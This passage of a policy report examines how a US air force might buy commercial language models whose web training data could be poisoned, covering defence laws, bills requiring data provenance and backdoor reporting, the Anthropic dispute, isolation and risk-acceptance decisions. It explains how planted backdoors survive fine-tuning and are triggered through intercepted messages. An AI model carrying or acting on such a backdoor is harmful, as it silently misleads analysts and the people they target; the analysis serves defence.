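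To make contractors follow the framework, the secretary must also amend the department's contracting rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), or "take other similar action." Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule, and only required the secretary to update Congress on progress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. There is no public sign that the department has finished the framework or the rule.

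A finished framework may still require less than AI Now wants. Congress told the secretary to keep the requirements in proportion to the risk, and to weigh "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the security benefits. A1 therefore overstates what US law requires. The law treats poisoned data as a risk to reduce and does not require a guarantee that nobody has compromised any part of the pipeline. A1 could still be right about what the law should require.

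Weighing delay favours the less demanding controls. Hashing the training data and screening it with a small model add so little to the work of training that a vendor could hardly object to either on grounds of delay. Requiring hardware attestation of the original training would be much harder to justify, because nobody can yet provide it for a leading model.

The wording of section 1513 also leaves gaps. The framework is to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how well contractors protect sensitive government information on their own computers. A contractor can protect that information perfectly and still download a poisoned web page as training data. The contract rule would apply to companies that have an agreement with the department itself, so a developer that supplies its model only through another company might escape it unless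 the department makes its contractors pass the terms on.

The section offers even less for Strand B. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, points out that it does not address the personal data in commercial models, which agencies or adversaries might reconstruct. The section does cover the theft and exposure of data, so it would help protect any intercepts that an armed force used for fine-tuning.

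### The other sections and their deadlines

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) set firmer dates, requiring a department-wide policy on AI security by 16 June 2026 and a report to the two armed services committees by 31 August. The policy must address threats including model tampering, data leakage, supply-chain attacks and malicious code hidden in saved model files. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning among the policy's subjects. In the statute, the term appears only in section 1513, although data poisoning could count as a supply-chain attack under section 1512.

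The report must identify gaps in the department's defences against threats specific to AI. It could therefore be the best official account of whether anyone checks training data. Neither the policy nor the report appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the department met the deadlines.

Section 1532 bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek and its backer High Flyer, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service. The secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. The ban is based on who made the model, not on its training data, so it would allow an American model trained on pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. A Chinese model would need a waiver even if it came with a complete record of its data.

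Section 1533 creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. The framework will include testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The "traceable" principle of 2020 mentions auditable data sources, so the framework may be the first place a provenance requirement appears.

An intelligence agency that wanted to use the model on intercepts would have further provisions to consider. Section 6601 requires the director of the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. Section 6603 calls for testing standards for common uses of AI, and also deals with publicly available models in classified settings. The standards must cover safety, transparency and trustworthiness, among other things, but the published summary does not mention where training data comes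 from. Section 6602 calls for template contract terms on data rights, but, as Toh notes, agencies do not have to use them.

### Two proposals from June 2026

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would create the most direct provenance requirement. Representative Bynum of Oregon offered it for the 2027 authorization act. It would forbid the department to sign, renew or extend a contract for anything that uses AI unless the contractor first submitted an AI bill of materials. The contractor would also have to provide an updated version within 48 hours of a request. For each dataset, the document would list the supplier, origin, country of origin, licence, processing history, an integrity reference such as a hash, and "the creator of the data contained in the dataset".

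The amendment's effect would depend on how strictly the department read that last entry. If officials insisted on the names of web authors, no web-trained model could qualify, and the amendment would amount to the ban that *Mind the Gap* stops short of proposing. If they accepted "various website owners", vendors could easily complete the entry, but the air force would learn almost nothing from it.

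Another clause supports a more useful reading, because it requires the bill of materials to contain enough detail for the department to assess quickly how a newly discovered problem with the data affects a system. After a warning about one hostile website, officials could make that assessment only if they had page addresses or hashes, or if the vendor could search them on request. However, the amendment sets the same requirement regardless of risk, so a model that summarises maintenance records would need the same document as one that suggests people for surveillance.

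Senator Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), concentrates on what happens after someone finds a problem. It would require companies that provide frontier models to the department to report poisoned or altered training data within 72 hours of discovering it, and a backdoor within seven days. The department would have to include the reporting clause in new contracts starting 30 days after the act became law and add it to existing contracts within 90 days.

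The reporting clause does not require vendors to look for poisoned data, so a vendor that never looks would have nothing to report. Vendors that do look might find too much to report. Pages from the Pravda network are already in Common Crawl, so many developers could have an incident to report now if the clause is read broadly. The bill leaves the secretary to issue guidance on which incidents count.

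The bill would also class AI that supports lethal targeting as "high-consequence". Before the department could use such a system in operations, a very senior official would have to approve it in writing, after tests that included adversarial conditions "where feasible". These rules would cover the intercept use if the model's suggestions fed a target list, but probably not the maintenance use. The bill would also restrict the use of AI to track or profile US persons in the United States, including with purchased data, but this would not protect the foreigners in the intercepts. The restriction comes close to AI Now's recommendation on limiting the purposes of data collection.

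The Senate referred S. 4656 to its Armed Services Committee on the day Gillibrand introduced it. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. Congress can include such proposals in the annual defence act, so a buyer should check the final text of the 2027 act before signing a contract.

### What officials ask for in practice

Until the formal rules are finished, much depends on what the department's own officials demand, and their instructions favour speed. According to GAO, the secretary's January 2026 strategy calls for a wartime footing and an "AI first" force, sets new timelines for AI development, and directs the department to measure new AI by its effect on missions. Under the strategy, Responsible AI should also use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". None of the criteria GAO describes concerns where a model's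 training data came from.

The department also has few people to enforce anything stricter. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) oversees responsible use, and had filled three of its ten authorised oversight posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). That month the department reported 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person in post. This ratio overstates the office's workload, because the military services and agencies do much of the work themselves. But checking a vendor's account of 15 trillion tokens takes specialists, and a service may not have any.

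In its October 2026 report, GAO recommended that the CDAO address its staffing needs and clarify roles in the forum where officials discuss Responsible AI problems. A separate GAO report found that the department was not prepared to share lessons from buying AI because its policies did not require anyone to collect them. Those lessons could have included contract terms on data rights and testing. If one office persuaded a vendor to disclose its filters, other offices might not learn of it.

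The department's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, are the best public evidence of what it has asked for. DefenseScoop asked whether and how officials had vetted the models before making the awards, but did not get a full answer. The Intercept later obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit. The documents commit the companies to build prototypes, brief officials on how their models perform, and join exercises that simulate real situations.

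In its account of those pages, The Intercept mentions no requirement to document training data or check it for poisoning. Such a requirement may still exist, because the government blacked out the descriptions of several later deliverables, along with a whole section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amended contract.

The agreements do cover data that the department gives the companies. The companies may receive its test datasets, as well as briefings on missions and threats to inform the "development / release of technologies". An air force that signs a similar clause should make sure it excludes intercepts.

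These deals are prototype agreements outside the standard procurement rules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*. An amendment to DFARS might therefore not apply to them, and the secretary would then have to rely on the "other similar action" that section 1513 allows.

Officials can be specific about a model when they want to be. In one of the released documents, the department asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom turn down a military request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that OpenAI called the document a draft and said it had rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whether or not the clause was signed, someone in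 the department wrote a contract term about how the model should behave, and the department could also write one about its training data.

### The case against Anthropic

The department's dispute with Anthropic was about the company's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, although the department's label for the company, "supply chain risk", suggests sabotage.

In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and Anthropic refused the term on 26 February. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

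Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". But on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

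The 2018 act defines supply-chain risk partly as the risk that someone might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. A foreign intelligence service that planted a backdoor through web pages would fit this description well. But the appeals court's majority relied on the word "manipulate", which it read as covering control without any bad motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority as looking at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Anthropic had kept the ability to enforce limits on a model that the department depended on. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for hostile actors who use deception.

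Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that two of the judges at the May hearing raised a concern closer to AI Now's, Claude's opacity, and that Judge Katsas described the department's worry as "The model is unpredictable." But other companies' models are opaque too, and the department later put models from Google, OpenAI and xAI on its classified networks. The government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust, because Anthropic might set "new red lines."

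There is a serious argument for the department's position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, stresses the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a vital system reserves control over lawful military uses, and a commander could reasonably worry about that. But better provenance records would not have settled the dispute, and a vendor could have avoided it by accepting the contract term, even with worse records.

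The 2018 act might still help against poisoned data. Deliberate poisoning by a foreign service would count as a risk even on Henderson's narrower reading, so the department could try to exclude a model if it had grounds to suspect sabotage. It is unclear whether missing records alone would be sufficient grounds, although the majority gave the department wide latitude on national security. The act does not oblige a vendor to open its files. At most, the threat of exclusion might persuade one to do so.

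On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also listed the case as ongoing in November, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

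### The British approach

Britain makes its own project teams responsible. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Its first part is a directive on how defence staff must apply the ministry's ethical principles when they develop, buy or use AI. One principle requires a system to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Another requires the relevant people to have an "appropriate" understanding of it, a term as flexible as the American wording.

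This is closer to the safety case that Khlaaf and West defend, because the team has to justify a particular system for its intended use. A British team buying a model for intercepts could ask for provenance evidence on those grounds, even without a law that specifically requires hashes. But the directive is addressed to the ministry's staff, so the vendor has to provide only what the team writes into the contract. A team under pressure to deliver might accept a general statement about data quality instead.

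### What a US buyer can obtain today

The table shows how much of the evidence a US military buyer could require in December 2026. "Negotiate" means the vendor may refuse to provide the evidence, and the buyer may then decline to buy.

| Evidence | Position | Rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation that the model does not come from DeepSeek or another banned source | Compel | Section 1532 |
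| Protection of sensitive military files on a contractor's computers | Compel, where the existing cybersecurity rules apply to the contract | Section 1513 would extend these rules |
| Dataset sources, hashes and processing history | Negotiate | The House amendment would require them |
| Notice of poisoned data or a backdoor | Negotiate | S. 4656 would require it |
| Screening results in the languages of the intercepts | Negotiate | None yet |
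| Hardware attestation of the military fine-tuning | Negotiate | None yet |
| A search for backdoors by someone with access to the weights | Negotiate | None yet |
| Records that link each score to the person who gave it | Negotiate, if the vendor kept them | None yet |
| Tests of how much personal data the model reveals | Negotiate | None yet |

Section 1513 is broad enough to support rules on several of the items marked "none yet", but it doesn't guarantee them. For now, the department has the most leverage before it awards a contract, when the vendor can still lose the sale. It gave up Claude over a single contract term, so it is evidently willing to use that leverage. As far as is publicly known, it has done so to widen what the military may do with a model, but not to find out what the model was trained on.

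For the intercepts, the air force should write its demands into the contract before choosing a vendor. It can borrow the 72-hour notice period from S. 4656 and add a duty to screen, which the bill's reporting clause lacks. If it buys through a company like Palantir, it should require that company to impose the same terms on the model's developer, because the developer holds the training data.

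## Deciding whether to accept, restrict, isolate or replace the model

If the vendor cannot account for the web pages used to train a model, someone in the air force still has to decide what to do with the model. Khlaaf and West use a defence term, "duty holder", for the person responsible for managing a risk. The duty holder can accept, restrict, isolate or replace the model.

| Choice | What speaks for it | What it leaves unsolved |
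|---|---|---|
| Accept the model and document the risk | The force gets a leading model quickly | Everything the tests could not rule out |
| Restrict it to roles where a hidden fault does little harm | A backdoor has little to damage | Staff may come to rely on it for more than the approved role |
| Run an isolated copy | Outsiders cannot query or alter it | Anything planted before delivery |
| Replace it with a model built for the military alone | The force can choose and record the data from the start | High cost, weaker ability, ordinary mistakes, insiders |

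A force can combine these options. The air force in the example has already chosen to isolate the model by having the vendor install it on a classified network.

### What isolation keeps out

An isolated copy runs on machines with no connection to the public internet, so an enemy cannot query it to extract what the force added, and an intruder cannot get in over the internet to change the weights. Suppliers are building whole sites for this purpose. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to run a commercial AI cloud inside data centres accredited for secret intelligence work. A small model needs much less hardware. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-20b produced 262 tokens a second on a single consumer graphics card, compared with 155 for OpenAI's GPT-5 over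 the internet.

Isolating a model does not protect against poisoned training data, because the backdoor is already in the weights and works without a connection to the person who planted it. The trigger arrives in the material the model is given to process. In the intercept case, the air force itself transfers the enemy's message, which contains the trigger, onto the classified network. The enemy doesn't need to see the output either, if it only wants the summary to leave someone out.

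Isolation is more useful with an open-weight model. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* explains that users can inspect, modify and run such models themselves, so the air force could run the backdoor tests that need the weights. But an enemy can download the same weights and practise attacks on them.

An isolated copy also stays the same until someone replaces it, which keeps the test results valid but conflicts with US policy. In a January 2026 memorandum, Secretary Hegseth called for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release and made this "a primary procurement criterion". Courtney, a US Navy officer, notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. A force that met the 30-day target would have to repeat its tests with every new model, and each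 model could have been trained on newly collected web pages.

### Military models with commercial foundations

Many models sold as military are commercial models with extra training. Scale AI, a US company that prepares training data, made Defense Llama by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3. Officials were trying it on classified networks by November 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). The extra training covered military doctrine and international humanitarian law, according to Scale AI's *Defense Llama*. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* lists target analysis among the uses. A military label does not prove that a model is good. The arms specialist N.R. Jenzen-Jones told The Intercept (2024) that an answer shown in Scale AI's advertising was "generic to the point of uselessness". Scale AI replied that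 the image was not meant to represent what the model could do.

Fine-tuning usually changes the base model's weights only slightly, so anything hidden in them stays there unless the new training happens to overwrite it. Even if a contractor had a perfect record of every military document it used for fine-tuning, the buyer would still know nothing about the trillions of tokens used to train the base model.

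EdgeRunner AI, a US start-up, fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million questions and answers drawn from military documents and websites. Its experiments suggest why fine-tuning is unlikely to overwrite a backdoor. The company wanted to keep the base model's general abilities, and FitzGerald and colleagues found only one statistically significant decline across six general tests at three settings. Training that changes these abilities so little could also leave a backdoor in place, although they did not test for one. More aggressive training damaged the model. In otherwise identical runs, raising the learning rate tenfold increased errors on a 5,000-question military test from 13 per cent above the finished model's to 128 per cent above.

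Three language models helped produce the fine-tuning data. One summarised each document, another wrote the questions and answers, and the third graded and corrected them. A buyer who wanted full provenance would have to investigate all three as well as the base model. A newer model, EdgeRunner-Camo, draws on 1.4 million conversations with an older military chatbot. It cut errors on key military tasks by up to 37 per cent, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026). A force can identify its own chatbot's users but not web authors, although a model wrote the other half of each conversation.

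Products built on the same base model share its faults. Fortune (2024) reported that Scale AI, Lockheed Martin and Oracle were all adapting Llama for defence or national security work. Oracle's version was meant to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose problems faster, which is close to the air force's first use. A backdoor in Llama could affect all three companies' products.

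The Department of Defense has discussed letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified material such as surveillance reports. The Decoder, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the department would keep ownership of the data, admit only company staff with security clearance, and try unclassified data first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the training would use copies of existing models in a secure data centre. The military versions would therefore still be shaped by the web data used to train the commercial models, and they would also contain secrets that users might extract.

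### The price of starting again

A force that wants to know all of a model's training data has to train the model from random weights and choose every source. The table compares two such projects, one using a million books of 100,000 words each and the other as much text as the hypothetical commercial model. Its figures are based on a reader who gets through 30 million words a year for $100,000 and a rented processor that does 400 trillion calculations a second for $2.50 an hour.

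| | A million books | Web scale |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 130 billion | 15 trillion |
| Weights in the model | 6.5 billion | 100 billion |
| Reading everything once | 3,300 person-years, $330 million | 375,000 person-years, $37.5 billion |
| Computing for one training run | About $9,000 | About $16 million |

The computing figures again assume six calculations per weight for each token. They leave out failed runs, engineers' pay, book licences and fine-tuning, so even the smaller project would probably cost millions before anyone was paid to read the training data. A rich country could afford the computing for either project, but not the people to check 15 trillion tokens.

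The books would supply less than 1 per cent as much text as the web, and less than half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Training methods have improved since then, but the model would still be far weaker than those the department uses now. It would be worst at the intercepts, because people do not text each other in the language of published books, and few of the million books would be in a less common language.

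Vetting training data by date would take much less work than reading it. Web pages archived before about 2018 are unlikely to contain text planted for language models, because hardly anyone had a reason to plant it then. Common Crawl records when it captured each page, so a developer could train only on the old snapshots. The resulting model would lack information about recent weapons, places and slang, and it would still contain personal data.

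EdgeRunner AI said in 2025 that it was experimenting with pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, on its own military collection. Its fine-tuned model gives some idea of what a small specialist model can do. In twelve comparisons with GPT-5 on military questions, it did better in three and worse in two, and seven were too close to call, perhaps only because the tests were small. On 142 questions about cyber operations, it made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5 at the same setting, but the uncertainty was larger than the difference. All of these questions had answers in official doctrine, so the scores are a poor guide to how the model would handle intercepted slang. The model was also built on OpenAI's web-trained base, which a model trained only on vetted text would lack.

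Khlaaf and colleagues concede that military-only models would still be inaccurate and that adversaries who could observe the outputs could still extract data. Replacing a commercial model with a military-only one mainly addresses sabotage, and even then the force has to vet its own data workers.

Switching to another commercial model does not address provenance, but the Pentagon has shown that it is possible. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, told Vincent in September that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Claude, and that users of the Maven targeting system much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in October, in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Michael had a policy to defend, and some of the reports that Toh and Mullins cite date from March, so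 neither account is enough to judge how well the change went. A force could also switch to a better-documented model, such as IBM's Granite or Ai2's OLMo, but it would still rely on web pages by unknown authors.

### The case for using the model anyway

Armed forces already run a lot of software whose origins they cannot fully trace. The US National Defense Strategy of 2022, which Courtney quotes, committed the department to being "a fast-follower where market forces are driving commercialization" of trusted AI. Rejecting every product with imperfect provenance would also rule out much of the open-source code on military computers, some of it written by volunteers whom nobody has met. Linux remained in use even after an engineer found in 2024 that one such volunteer had spent about two years winning trust in order to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux systems.

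The engineer noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and traced the fault through the code, which nobody can do with a model's weights. In a related argument about export controls, Khlaaf and colleagues say that AI's hardware and ordinary software are familiar parts with established methods of review, and that AI differs in what it learns from data. The comparison with commercial software therefore shows that militaries can live with an imperfect record, but they have done so with better means of finding and removing faults than they have for models.

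Courtney argues that the amount of checking should depend on the system's role, and proposes three tiers. Office tools such as chatbots would get automated checks within 72 hours. Mission aids would get a 15-day review when they move from one service to another. Safety-critical AI, including targeting, would need a full assurance case, which is much like a safety case. The principle is sound and fits Khlaaf and West's view that safety depends on context. But the middle tier includes both predictive maintenance and aids to intelligence analysis, so both of the air force's uses could fall into it. It would be better to base the checks on who can put text in front of the model and whether anybody would notice a bad answer. Courtney also warns that a system could pass an assurance case for its performance and still be vulnerable to deliberate attack, and recommends making adversarial tests compulsory.

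Khlaaf and West reject the view that a model is acceptable if it makes no more mistakes than the average analyst it would replace. They argue that safety analysis is about the harm a system may do while carrying out its task, and that doing the task as well as a person does not show what that harm could be. They also say that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people, and that developers of self-driving cars have used misleading human comparisons to excuse unreliable systems.

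The difference in how people and models fail matters most here. Tired translators make unrelated mistakes, whereas a backdoor can make every copy of a model fail at once, at a time the enemy chooses. An average error rate doesn't show this difference, so human performance is a poor basis for deciding how dangerous the model may be. It is still a fair basis for judging whether the model would be useful. The duty holder cannot ignore the present system, because refusing the model may leave most intercepts unread.

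Hegseth argues against delay in his memorandum, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Congress was more cautious in section 1513, where it tells the department to weigh the harm from delay against security. Delay can lead to deaths if a model would have found a real threat sooner. Khlaaf and West reply that the United States developed its methods of risk analysis during the nuclear arms race, and that lower standards would give China and other adversaries more weaknesses to exploit. Their history shows that a country can keep safety limits under military pressure, but not how much harm a month's delay would do in a particular war.

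Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, support faster adoption but object to rushed evaluation. They argue that when nobody has worked out where a model fails, soldiers learn to distrust it and then work around it. In May the department increased the number of AI vendors authorised on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. Some of the delay in adoption therefore comes from a shortage of testers, which the department could fix without lowering its standards.

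### Whether an attack can have a failure rate

Engineers often express acceptable risk as a safety integrity level (SIL), which grades how reliably a protective function must work. Khlaaf and West give these values.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
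| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |

Suppose that 20 dangerous recurring faults develop in the air force's fleet each year, and that its safety authority will tolerate missing one every 50 years, or 0.02 a year. The checks together must reduce the risk by a factor of

20 / 0.02 = 1,000,

so they may miss no more than 0.1 per cent of such faults.

The vendor should not choose that limit. Khlaaf and West draw here on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technical experts estimate the risk and public institutions decide how much is acceptable. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Starr also distinguished total harm to society from harm to each individual. That distinction matters for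 the intercepts because a model with a low average error rate can still seriously harm a family it wrongly links to an enemy.

The levels fit accidents much better than attacks. IEC 61508, the main international standard that uses them, applies its failure rates to random hardware faults. For software, it prescribes stricter development methods at higher levels. A model with a working backdoor fails whenever the enemy delivers the trigger, not at random.

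An assessor could still estimate the chance that such a backdoor exists, which is p₁ × p₂ in the earlier notation. In the intercept case the trigger is so easy to deliver that p₃ is close to 1, so the chance of failure under attack is about the same. With the earlier illustrative figure of 24 per cent for p₁, the model could meet SIL 2 only if p₂ were below about 4 per cent, and SIL 3 only if it were below about 0.4 per cent. No published experiment supports either figure. Any estimate would be a personal judgement, and the enemy could make it wrong by trying harder.

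The duty holder can avoid relying on that number by assuming that the attack works and asking whether the other checks still meet the limit. Suppose that trials show engineers miss 5 per cent of known recurring faults when they read the original records, and that the air force's older software, which simply counts repeated faults, misses 1 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss

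0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05 per cent,

which is within the limit of 0.1 per cent even if the model misses everything. The air force then has to justify the model by the time it saves or the extra faults it finds. The calculation fails if engineers start trusting the summaries and stop reading the records, a tendency known as automation bias, so they should read the records first.

Such a calculation doesn't work for the intercepts under the air force's proposal, because analysts would see only the people the model flags, and nothing else would catch anyone it missed.

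### The two decisions

Suppose that all the tests described earlier came out clean and that the vendor still supplied no page hashes or screening results. For the maintenance records, the duty holder could sign this statement:

The case for accepting the model depends on the claim that a defect in it, whether accidental or planted, will not raise the risk of missing a dangerous recurring fault above the safety authority's limit. The installed version missed no recurring fault in 30,000 past records. Without the model, engineers and the counting software together miss about 0.05 per cent of known faults, against a limit of 0.1 per cent. However, the air force cannot trace the training data or rule out a trigger, and engineers and the counting software may sometimes miss the same unusual fault. The air force should accept this version for this task and document the risk, provided that engineers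 read the records before the summary and the counting software stays in use. Approval ends if either condition lapses or the vendor changes the model.

This is an acceptance with a restriction attached, and it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the web data.

For the intercepts, the duty holder should refuse the original proposal, but could approve a smaller role in which the model adds to the analysts' work and takes nothing away. Analysts would go on choosing messages by their existing methods, and the model could only recommend more. If a backdoor then hid someone, the air force would lose the extra help but would be no worse off than before. The statement might read:

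The case for using the model is that it can draw attention to messages analysts would otherwise miss, and that a backdoor planted to make it skip messages would not reduce what they already find. The model found every invented suspect in 30,000 test messages, and its suggestions did not change when testers replaced real names with invented ones. It runs on an isolated network, and the vendor may not reuse the messages. However, nobody can trace the training text in these languages, an enemy can put a trigger in any message, and the air force has no sound estimate of the chance of a backdoor. The tests also cannot show that the model treats every real community fairly. The decision is to refuse the use as proposed but allow a six-month trial in which the model may add messages to the analysts' queue but may not remove or rank down any. A linguist must read the original message before the force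 watches anyone, and nobody may go on a target list because of the model's output. Analysts will also read a random 1 per cent of the messages that the model passed over.

If an enemy agent sent 100 messages and the model ignored them all, the random sample would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one, and the analyst would still have to recognise its importance. The larger danger is that the air force cuts the number of analysts after a successful trial. Those remaining would do less of the existing searching, and the model's omissions would matter again. The approval should therefore end if the air force reduces those searches.

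The duty holder could reconsider giving the model a larger role if the vendor supplied screening results in the relevant languages and a searchable list of page hashes. Even then, the air force would need another way to find the people the model leaves out.
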